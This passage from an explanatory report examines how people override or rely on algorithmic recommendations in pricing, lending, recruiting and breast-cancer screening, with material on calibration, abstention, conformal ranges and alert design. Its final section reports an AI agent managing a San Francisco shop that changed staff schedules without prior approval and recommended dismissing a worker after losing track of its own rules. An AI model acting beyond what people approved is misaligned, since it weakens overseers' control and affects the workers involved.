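Overrides also affect the recommendations managers receive later, if the system learns from the results. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen and colleagues, reports that early overrides are valuable because they improve what the algorithm learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors. Managers and the algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the managers' judgement differs enough from the algorithm's to add something and is not too biased.

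An early override can help by producing data at a price the algorithm would not have tried. At Zalando, a manager's deep discount on a popular jacket might provide the only evidence of how such jackets sell at that price. Blocking every override would remove that evidence, and a two-week trial would not measure the loss.

To learn from overrides, though, the system has to link each result to the price actually charged. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) considers whether the result after an override should be attributed to the person or to the algorithm. If the software recommends €120 for a night in a holiday flat, but the owner charges €150 and the flat stays empty, the empty night is evidence about €150. A system that recorded only its own recommendation would wrongly learn that €120 was too high.

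Recording both prices solves that problem, but a model that learns from managers' discounts may underestimate how much a lower price increases sales, because managers tend to discount products they expect to sell badly. Randomly blocking a few overrides would help, since it would show how similar products sell without the discount.

### What an override log has to record

A firm might hope to learn from its log of overrides whether its staff are adding information. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Discretion in the Loop*, using unusually detailed records from Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help them. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings, marked which of 20 kinds of action they had taken and wrote 1,888 comments.

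The researchers paired students who looked almost identical in the data available to an algorithm. They made many copies of the records, randomly swapping the advisers' actions within each pair. If advisers had used only what was in the data, and their actions had no effect, the real records should look like the shuffled ones. For five kinds of action, the link between the action and the student's grades or enrolment was significantly stronger in the real records. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, so about two-thirds were plausibly based on information that the algorithm lacked.

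The numbers only make expertise plausible. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind cannot establish it on their own, because an adviser's knowledge and the effect of the adviser's action can produce the same pattern. For example, students who asked for help with next term's timetable were probably going to enrol anyway. Some actions were associated with worse results, probably because advisers took them with students who were already struggling. The comments helped to separate these explanations. One adviser had recommended classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult for the student.

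The problem is worse for prices because a discount normally raises sales even if the manager picked the product at random. The test would therefore show a link whether or not the manager knew anything. A useful log of price overrides would need more than the two prices and the sales figures.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The recommendation and the inputs behind it at the time | Shows whether the system already had the manager's information. Schechtman and colleagues had no record of the software's past predictions |
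| Who made the decision | Skill varies: the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm in the study by Angelova and colleagues did so on fairness as well as accuracy |
| The specific reason, written before the result is known | "Supplier says the style is being discontinued" can be checked later, and "price too high" cannot |
| Cases where the manager accepted the recommendation | Gives the overrides something to be compared with |
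| Results until the stock is gone | Captures later markdowns that a two-week figure leaves out |
| Whether the firm blocked the override at random | Separates the manager's knowledge from the effect of the discount and from whatever prompted it |

Random blocking is the most informative of these and need not cost much. A firm with 10,000 overrides a year could block one in twenty, which would give it 500 cases showing what happens when the algorithm's price stands. That is enough for only broad comparisons by manager, product type and stated reason. Blocking is easier to justify for jacket prices than for loans or medical care, where it would leave a person with a decision that an employee believed was wrong.

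## Loan decisions: disagreeing when the stated reasons contradict each other

Lenders rarely learn whether they were right to reject an applicant, because they have no repayment record to check. A loan officer therefore needs some sign in the file that a recommendation is likely to be wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports one from a field experiment, in which evaluators who disagreed with an algorithm were more likely to improve the decision if the algorithm's stated reasons were inconsistent.

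The evaluators first judged each loan application on their own, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Across four conditions, they had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or didn't see the algorithm's rationale, meaning the factors it highlighted as important. The final decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied between conditions.

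The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu attributes the gain to relatively few cases in which an evaluator corrected the algorithm's error. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The corrections mostly helped good applicants. Wrongful rejections fell, and approvals of borrowers who later defaulted did not rise significantly.

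An officer needs strong evidence to override a rejection, because a bad loan usually costs more than a good one earns. Suppose a loan earns €1,000 if the borrower repays and loses €4,000 if they default. An officer following the cost rule for overrides should reverse a rejection only if the applicant is more than 4,000/(4,000 + 1,000), or 80%, likely to repay. A good impression of the applicant will seldom justify that much confidence when an accurate model has recommended rejection.

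### A file that points both ways

Suppose a bakery owner applies for €10,000 and the algorithm recommends rejection. The screen highlights the three factors that counted most:

- no missed payments in three years;
- sales up 15% in the past year;
- existing debts equal to one month's sales.

All three seem to favour the applicant. Wang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency algorithm self-contradiction.

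A model can produce such a file without any error in its arithmetic. Suppose it adds up points for risk and recommends rejecting anyone who scores above zero. The three highlighted factors lower the bakery's score by 1.9 points, but 40 others, each too small to appear on the screen, raise it by 2.3. The total is 0.4, so the model recommends rejection. That score is close to the cut-off and depends on many weak signals, some of which may be out of date. The cause could also be a data error, such as a repaid loan that the system still lists as open. Either way, the evaluator has a specific reason to look further.

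The reasons may also only seem to contradict each other. The model might treat a 15% rise in sales as a risk, because fast-growing bakeries often run short of cash. A screen that shows whether each factor raised or lowered the risk score would prevent this misunderstanding.

Disagreeing with the algorithm's general approach is a less useful reason to override it than finding a contradiction in its stated reasons. Suppose an evaluator thinks the algorithm rejects too many young businesses. It has rejected 100, and 70 of them would repay. Approving all 100 would earn €70,000 from those that repay and lose €120,000 on the rest. Now suppose the stated reasons contradict each other in 20 of the files, and 18 of those applicants would repay. Approving only these 20 would earn €18,000 and lose €8,000.

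The numbers are invented, but the experiment found the same contrast. Evaluators disagreed more when they made decisions differently from the algorithm, but this added no value. They also disagreed more when the stated reasons contradicted each other, and this helped them disagree at the right time. A contradiction singles out particular files, while an opinion about young businesses applies to every young business.

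### Explanations need evidence to check them against

According to Lu's research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing the AI's rationale increased the value of evaluators and the AI working together when evaluators had rich information, and reduced it when they had limited information. An evaluator who has bank statements can check whether the bakery's debts really are small, but one who has only a short application form has to accept the stated reason on trust or reject it on a hunch.

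Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only machine explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate and narrowed gender gaps. The combination prompted them to rethink cases, and they linked newly noticed details to others they had overlooked. Lu and Zhang also wrote *The Power of Disagreement* with a third researcher, and the two studies have similar settings, so this one is not fully independent confirmation.

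Other evidence suggests that explanations can provoke unhelpful disagreement. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) examines what happens when an algorithm seems to rely on different causes from those its user believes in. For example, a loan officer may think that low income leads to default, while the algorithm's predictions seem to depend on how long applicants have held their jobs. The paper's field experiment found that explanations made such conflicts more pronounced and affected the quality of people's decisions. An officer might therefore reject a sound recommendation because the reason for it is unfamiliar.

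An explanation can also make a wrong recommendation persuasive. "Three addresses in five years" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan, unless the officer can see that the applicant is a soldier the army keeps moving. This may be why the rationale did harm when evaluators had limited information, although the harm could also have come from evaluators rejecting correct recommendations.

If a lender already knows that its model is biased, it should tell staff directly. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people without financial training judged partly synthetic loan applications with help from a biased model. They made fairer decisions than the model alone, but adding explanations to disclosures about the bias did not make their decisions any fairer. An explanation that satisfies a borrower's legal right to one will also not necessarily help a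 loan officer find errors.

### What loan officers can add

Loan officers can also collect soft information, facts and impressions that are hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the value of this information at a Chinese small-business lender. The company used a fully automated system from 2021 until mid-2023, then brought back loan officers, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped the system from charging risky borrowers more.

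The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision. The study covered 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans. They added an average of only 0.2 yuan per 100 yuan lent, and this amount varied with what they knew and the pressures on them.

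| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote unusually long comments | 25% | +0.4 |
| Comments discussed the business's prospects | 14% | +0.2 |
| Comments mentioned family support | 13% | +0.5 |
| Comments explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
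| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| The employee handling the application was in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | 41% | −0.7 |

The last three rows are the study's measures of conflicts of interest. A shared home province appeared to do more harm through favouritism than good through any local knowledge it gave the officer. Officers rarely visited remote areas, so employees there had more opportunity to make a weak application look strong. Officers who were behind had a reason to approve doubtful loans, and the company displayed everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

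The 9% gain in profit came mainly from larger loans, so it does not show that officers were better than the AI at judging who would repay. Officers approved credit limits 27% higher on average, and they approved many applicants whom the AI had rejected. The company usually recovers the principal even when borrowers fall behind, and its methods can include pressuring them through relatives and business associates. A lender that could not or would not do this might lose money on the same extra credit.

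The AI's profit is also an estimate, since the company did not follow its recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues assumed that borrowers given a lower limit would have borrowed proportionally less and been just as likely to default. When they assumed that borrowers would have taken the same amount, up to the AI's limit, only two of the five soft-information measures remained significant. All three measures of conflicts of interest remained significant, so the finding that conflicts do harm is firmer than the finding about soft information.

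In July 2024, the company began to base half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of the loans they had approved. Comments about business prospects and family support then became more valuable, and the harm associated with shared origins and remote areas shrank. But falling behind colleagues did more harm than before. So did two behaviors that the study treats as signs of algorithm aversion: making poor changes to loans for borrowers with debts elsewhere, which the AI is better at assessing, and asking for documents that the AI had already processed. The second is a debatable sign of aversion, because an officer who suspects a data error has good reason to ask for the original document.

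In a randomised experiment on car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025, *Rise of the Machines*) found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues explain that the human underwriters had an incentive to charge too little to win business, and were worse at processing the data in complex cases. But the experiment did not test whether people could improve on the algorithm's recommendations.

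*Second Opinions* offers evidence that human reviewers can find risks an AI model misses. It uses data from the online lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. Among borrowers with identical visible credit profiles, the reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted.

Meetings and checks take time, so officers need to know where to look. Liu (2022) found in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that loan officers used striking facts in the data as red flags for where to seek soft information. A rationale that contradicts itself could serve the same purpose. The bakery owner's officer could ask about old loans and recent sales in the meeting, rather than reverse the rejection because of the contradiction alone.

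Soft information may become harder to interpret as applicants use AI to write about themselves. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The share written using large language models varied from 0% to 75%. At 15% to 30%, more qualified borrowers won approval and default rates did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so similar in style that evaluators found them less informative and put in less effort, and the approved loans performed worse.

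### When reviewers stop looking

Reviewers may also put in less effort because the system is good. Dell'Acqua tested this in an earlier experiment, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 job applications. They had to pick candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold, and Dell'Acqua could check their picks against the candidates' results in an international skills survey. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which kind they had.

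Recruiters with AI of any quality did better on average than those without it, and those with perfect recommendations did best. But recruiters with the 75% system were more accurate than those with the 85% system. The 75% group also spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the AI automatically. The difference in accuracy between these two groups was statistically significant on a scale that took recruiters' confidence into account, but not on a count of right and wrong decisions.

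In Dell'Acqua's model, a better system can lead to worse decisions because a reviewer checks a case carefully only when the recommendation leaves enough doubt to justify the effort. Suppose a recruiter with the 75% system checks 80 of 100 applications and corrects every error among them. If a quarter of the other 20 recommendations are wrong, 5 errors remain. With the 85% system, the recruiter checks only 40. If 15% of the other 60 are wrong, 9 errors remain.

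This arithmetic, like the model, assumes that a careful reviewer is always right. Real reviewers can replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. More experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones when the AI was perfect but better with the 75% system, and they accounted for most of that system's advantage. A firm with inexperienced reviewers therefore has less to gain from keeping them alert.

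Some experts seem less easily swayed by algorithms. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions, where reviewers' decisions hardly changed in response to arbitrary variation in an algorithm's predictions. Their professional discretion and the institution they worked in may have protected them from its influence. But this resistance is useful only if reviewers still respond to predictions that contain real information.

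Dell'Acqua suggests keeping staff attentive with stronger incentives and more engaging tasks, which makes more sense than buying a less accurate system. The procedure in *The Power of Disagreement* may also help, since evaluators who must decide before seeing the recommendation cannot simply copy it. However, someone then has to read every file, including the many that the algorithm would have judged correctly.

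Officers also put in less effort when they are tired. At the Chinese lender, their contribution per 100 yuan lent was about 0.2 yuan lower during the busiest hours and 0.4 yuan lower around public holidays. A lender could spread difficult files more evenly through the day.

Another option is to show the recommendation only to the reviewer's manager. Lu's research summary describes a field experiment of this approach with buyers at a Chinese environmental technology company. When buyers saw the AI's recommendations, they relied on them too much, put in less effort and increased costs. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder, partly because they were competing with the AI and knew their managers could use it to check their work.

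## Breast-screening software that says when it is unsure

A loan officer who uses contradictory reasons as a warning sign has to spot the contradiction, but some software marks the doubtful cases itself. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on such a system in Germany's breast-screening programme. In the study, called PRAIM, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the scans of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 between July 2021 and February 2023.

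Two radiologists independently read each woman's scan, a set of four X-ray images. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Software from Vara, a Berlin company that employed some of the study's authors, sorts the scans into three groups.

| Software's assessment | Share of scans | What a radiologist using it sees |
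|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 57% | A "normal" tag in the worklist |
| Doubtful | 42% | No label |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Nothing at first. If the radiologist passes the scan as unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks for a second look |

Leaving doubtful scans unlabelled is a form of abstention, in which a system gives no output when it is too uncertain. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had proposed letting software decide high-confidence cases on its own and refer the rest to a radiologist. PRAIM used a more cautious design in which radiologists read every scan, including those tagged normal.

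The request for a second look appears when the software is confident and the radiologist disagrees. Like the loan evaluators, radiologists must commit to a judgement before they see the request.

### What the second looks found

Radiologists read 260,739 of the women's scans with the software. It rated 3,959 of these highly suspicious, but in 1,726 cases the radiologist had already reached the same view and no alert appeared. The other 2,233 scans triggered alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

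So only about one alert in eleven led to a diagnosis. But 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. That may be a slight overcount, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have caught some of them.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study could not establish how often they were right. A woman whose radiologist dismissed an alert usually had no further tests, so a missed cancer would be found only later. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check after two to three years.

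The confident "normal" tags were sometimes wrong too. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with that tag, or one in about 7,700. Those in the control group found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software had also rated normal, or one in about 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but it did not stop them from objecting, since they sent about 5% of these scans to a consensus conference in both groups. With so few cancers, the difference could also be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read with the software.

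### Radiologists chose when to use the software

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a great deal because scans were not randomly assigned to the two groups. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used Vara's viewer to submit a report, and radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each scan. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images at once. This left the control group with more than its share of difficult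 scans. The researchers learned of this habit while still collecting data and had to change their planned analysis.

The researchers estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI viewer, given the software's tag, and gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it. Suppose a pair used the viewer for 90 of 100 scans tagged normal. Each of those 90 scans gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9.

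Before the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment. The unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The adjustment is reasonable, but it accounts only for the pair of radiologists and the tag. If radiologists also switched viewers because of something they saw in a scan, some bias would remain. The researchers tested for remaining bias by analysing a placebo that should have had no effect. They estimated its effect at 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone undetected, though probably not one large enough to explain the whole gain.

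It is also unclear how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women. Over half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, and some of these cases would never have become dangerous. Their detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a statistically significant increase.

### Later trials

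The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results for about 106,000 women. The trial's software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of 31,301 women in which the software went further and classed low-risk scans as normal without a radiologist.

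| Study | Who read the low-risk scans | Cancers found per 1,000 women with AI | Without AI | Change in reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | 6.7 | 5.7 | Not measured |
| MASAI | One radiologist | 6.4 | 5.0 | −44% |
| Study described by AuntMinnie | Nobody | 7.3 | 6.3 | −64% |

In the study that AuntMinnie describes, recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women.

The MASAI trial also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure and may have been better. Screening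 caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. It caught a larger share of invasive cancers with AI, but not of in situ cancers, which eases the worry that AI mainly finds harmless ones.

None of this confirms PRAIM's combination of tags, blanks and second looks. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, calculated an average effect for MASAI and two other trials but advised against using it because the trials addressed different questions. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

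### From a score to a label

Vara's software gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of cancer. A developer can find the actual chance by counting the cancers among past scans that scored about 0.8. If 90 in 1,000 had cancer, the calibrated probability is 9%. The same check works for a language model that states its confidence in words.

A calibrated system is useful only if it also separates high-risk cases from low-risk ones. In PRAIM, doctors diagnosed cancer in about 6 in 1,000 women. Software that gave every woman a probability of 0.6% would have been well calibrated, but it would not have shown which women were more likely to have cancer.

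The next step is to choose thresholds. Suppose a shop's software estimates the probability p that a card payment is fraudulent. Accepting a fraudulent payment costs €200, blocking a genuine one costs €10, and having an employee check costs €2. If the employee always gets it right, the shop should

- accept the payment without a check if p × 200 < 2, so when p is below 1%;
- block it without a check if (1 − p) × 10 < 2, so when p is above 80%;
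- have the employee check everything in between.

The middle band is where the software abstains. An employee who makes mistakes is worth consulting less often, and the band should be narrower.

Verboom and colleagues tested a rule of this kind in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025). As Healthcare in Europe explains, their software produced both a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. It decided alone only when it was confident, and two radiologists read the other scans. The best measure of uncertainty was entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

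H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is highest, at 1, when p is 50%, and falls to about 0.14 when p is 2% or 98%. With this measure, the hybrid approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 scans and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, rates similar to those of two radiologists. AJMC reports that the AI was more accurate on the scans it marked as certain. But entropy is calculated from the probability, so if the software wrongly puts the chance of cancer at 2%, the entropy will be wrongly low too. In a press release from RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the study, Verboom said "We're not there yet" about sending women home without a radiologist reading their scans.

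### Putting a range around a stock forecast

A manager setting an order quantity needs a range rather than a label. Conformal prediction builds this range from the system's past errors, and a retailer can use it without knowing how the system works.

Suppose a store has 99 past forecasts for weeks the system was not trained on, and wants a range that contains actual demand 90% of the time.

1. For each forecast, the store records how many units it missed by, ignoring the direction.
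2. It sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the error in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this is 14 units.
4. It adds and subtracts 14 from each new forecast, so a forecast of 100 becomes 86 to 114.

Suppose the store orders one pallet for demand of up to 110 units and two pallets for anything more. The forecast of 100 suggests one pallet, but part of the range lies above 110, so the system raises an uncertainty alert, a signal that its output on this case is less reliable than usual and needs a person's attention. With a forecast of 90, the range would be 76 to 104, and the system would not raise an alert because one pallet would cover the whole range.

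The 90% is mathematically guaranteed if the new week resembles the old ones. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, which would put actual demand inside the range. In general, with n past errors and a permitted miss rate of α, the store uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With only eight past errors and a 90% target, that would be position nine, which does not exist, so a part launched two months ago cannot have a 90% range based on its own weekly record.

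The guarantee is an average over cases. If nine in ten forecasts are for ordinary weeks and one in ten is for a promotion, the range could contain demand in 95% of ordinary weeks and only 45% of promotions, because

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The 90% figure would badly mislead a manager planning a promotion. It may also be too high for the forecasts that trigger alerts, because these are not a random sample.

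One remedy is to divide each past error by the usual swing in that product's sales before sorting. If the 90th smallest result is 1.4, a product whose sales usually swing by 5 units gets a range of plus or minus 7, and one whose sales swing by 20 gets plus or minus 28. The ranges then fit each product better, though the guarantee still holds only on average.

The store also needs to measure its forecast errors correctly. If it treats sales as demand in weeks when a product sold out, it may record a small error for a forecast that was far too low, and its forecast ranges will be too narrow for the products that run out most often.

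### Confident and wrong on unfamiliar cases

Past errors are also a poor guide when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's mammography software ran at 12 London sites in 2023 without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using scans from around 2016. The software flagged 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds, and the software's figures fell to 6.7% and 10%.

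The software could still rank scans. In both the old and new data, a breast with cancer had about a 98% chance of scoring higher than one without. But a given score no longer meant what it had in 2016. Newer equipment may have contributed. In the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of scans from a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% from its predecessor.

This mistake was easy to notice because staff could count flags the same day. If the thresholds had shifted the other way, the software would have flagged too few women, and the first sign might have been cancers appearing months or years later. Even the flag rate was unreliable, because the mix of women attending varied a lot from week to week.

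A system can give its most confident answers on cases unlike any it has learned from. Suppose a retailer trains a model on discounts between 0% and 20%, and it estimates the probability that a product will sell out at a discount of x% as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2(x − 10))).

At a 10% discount the probability is 50%, and at 20% it is 88%. At 60% it is 99.995%, although the training data included no discount that large. The formula gives a more confident prediction the further the discount is from 10%, regardless of how many similar cases were in the training data. Perhaps shoppers take a 60% discount as a sign that something is wrong with the product.

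Entropy would not help here, because it is close to zero when p is 99.995%. Conformal prediction would not help either if all the past errors came from discounts of up to 20%. The retailer needs a separate check for inputs outside the range of the training data, and should send those cases to a person whatever the stated confidence. This check still cannot catch a street festival that nobody has entered in the system, because the inputs look normal.

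### Two accurate models, two different scores

Another way to detect uncertainty is to compare one model's predictions with a second model's. For the college admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, researchers built two models to predict whether a selective American university would admit each of 19,545 applicants. Both used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. They were about equally accurate. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10, based on which tenth of its predicted probabilities the applicant fell into.

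The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points. They disagreed most often in the middle of the scale, where the decisions were hardest. An admissions officer who saw a 6 could not tell that an equally good model would have given the same person a 3.

The researchers chose at random which model's score officers saw. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data rule out an effect of more than about one point. One point is small in absolute terms, but it would be about a quarter of these applicants' chance of admission, which was only about 4%.

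Officers may have given the score little weight, or relied on it but treated small differences as noise. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should spend their time, and never used it to reject anyone automatically. At a company that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 5, the choice between two equally good models would determine whether some people were rejected.

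A deployer with two such models could show both scores, or raise an alert when they differ. An alert for any difference would have fired on 73% of these applications, which is too many to be useful. Requiring a gap of at least three points would have reduced that to about 21%, and a gap of at least four to about 9%. Even when the scores agreed, both could be far too low for an applicant with excellent recommendation letters, because neither model had the letters as input.

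### How many alerts, and what they should ask

The number of alerts has to be manageable for the people who answer them. PRAIM's radiologists saw about 9 alerts per 1,000 scans. They took a median of 99 seconds to read highly suspicious scans, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled ones, so the alerts added roughly ten minutes of work per 1,000 scans. At 100 alerts per 1,000, they would add nearly two hours. More of them would probably also be false, and radiologists might start dismissing them without looking.

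Developers often set thresholds with workload in mind. Vara chose its thresholds so that about 60% of scans would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would count as highly suspicious. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to integrate AI, describes another study that set one threshold to exclude about half of all scans and another to produce the usual number of consensus conferences.

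The shop that checks card payments can do the same. Suppose 300 payments a day fall between its thresholds of 1% and 80%, but its staff can check only 100. Each check then takes time that another payment needs, so it costs more than €2. If the shop counts each check as costing €5, it should accept payments below 2.5%, block those above 50% and check the rest. It can keep raising that figure until about 100 payments a day are left to check. This is better than checking the first 100 that arrive, because staff spend their time on the payments where a check is worth most.

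An alert can prompt people to look closer or recommend what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, which they describe in an article for the business school INSEAD. In some games, the software showed players the best move at critical moments. In others it only showed them that the moment was critical, and in others it gave no help.

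Both signals led to better results than no help. Instructions improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. Players told only to look closer improved less at first, but they also played better afterwards. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of instructions from these simpler signals, while novices benefited less from them.

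A chess player who follows an instruction has to continue from a position someone else chose. Stock orders and scans are mostly separate cases, so instructions may do less harm to later decisions than they do in chess. The software's advice was also extremely accurate, so the results favour instructions more than results from most workplaces would. Poulidis and colleagues recommend instructions when speed matters more than reflection, as when two aircraft are about to collide, provided the advice is reliable.

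PRAIM's alert falls between the two. It shows the radiologist where to look and requires an answer, but leaves the decision open. A stock alert could similarly read, "This order is too small if demand exceeds 110. Do you know of anything that could push it that high?" A manager who knows about a festival can supply that private information in seconds, whereas an alert that reads only "Low confidence" gives the manager nothing to act on.

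The display also has to show why a label is missing. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a Scottish screening service where an old coding error kept 29% of women's scans from reaching the AI. Of the scans that did reach it, the AI left 10% unread because they met its exclusion criteria. If a missing label can also mean that the software is unsure, staff cannot tell whether a scan needs a careful reader because it is doubtful or a technician because the software never received it.

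## An AI shop manager that recommended dismissing a worker

In the summer of 2026, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, recommended that a San Francisco shop dismiss a worker. It had first proposed only a warning, but changed its recommendation after staff gave it more information. Unlike mammography software, a large language model can give reasons for its recommendations and respond to objections.

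Andon Labs, an AI research startup, opened the shop, Andon Market, in April 2026 as an experiment. Its manager, Luna, is an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks itself. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and left it to choose the stock and hire staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna, lists changes to employees' schedules among the decisions that no person had approved in advance.

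### How a warning became a dismissal

Under Luna's employee handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded only six of these and let the other 11 pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the worker also bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission.

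Luna did not apply its own rule because it had lost track of the handbook. A language model works only from the text in front of it, so an agent that runs for months has to store notes and look them up again. Luna had stopped looking this one up. The recommendation then developed in stages:

1. Staff at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the rules.
2. Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning.
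3. A member of staff told Luna that the worker had already had several formal talks, including written warnings.
4. Luna recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability. It offered a final warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Andon Labs could have refused Luna's recommendation to dismiss the worker, since the lab legally employs the shop's staff. Having a person make the final decision also matters where the law limits automated decisions about people. But according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the lab's test for overruling Luna was whether a decision broke the law or ethical standards, and co-founder Lukas Petersson thought this one broke neither. A reviewer who checks only whether a dismissal is legal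 and ethical could still approve one based on a factual mistake.

### What remains disputed

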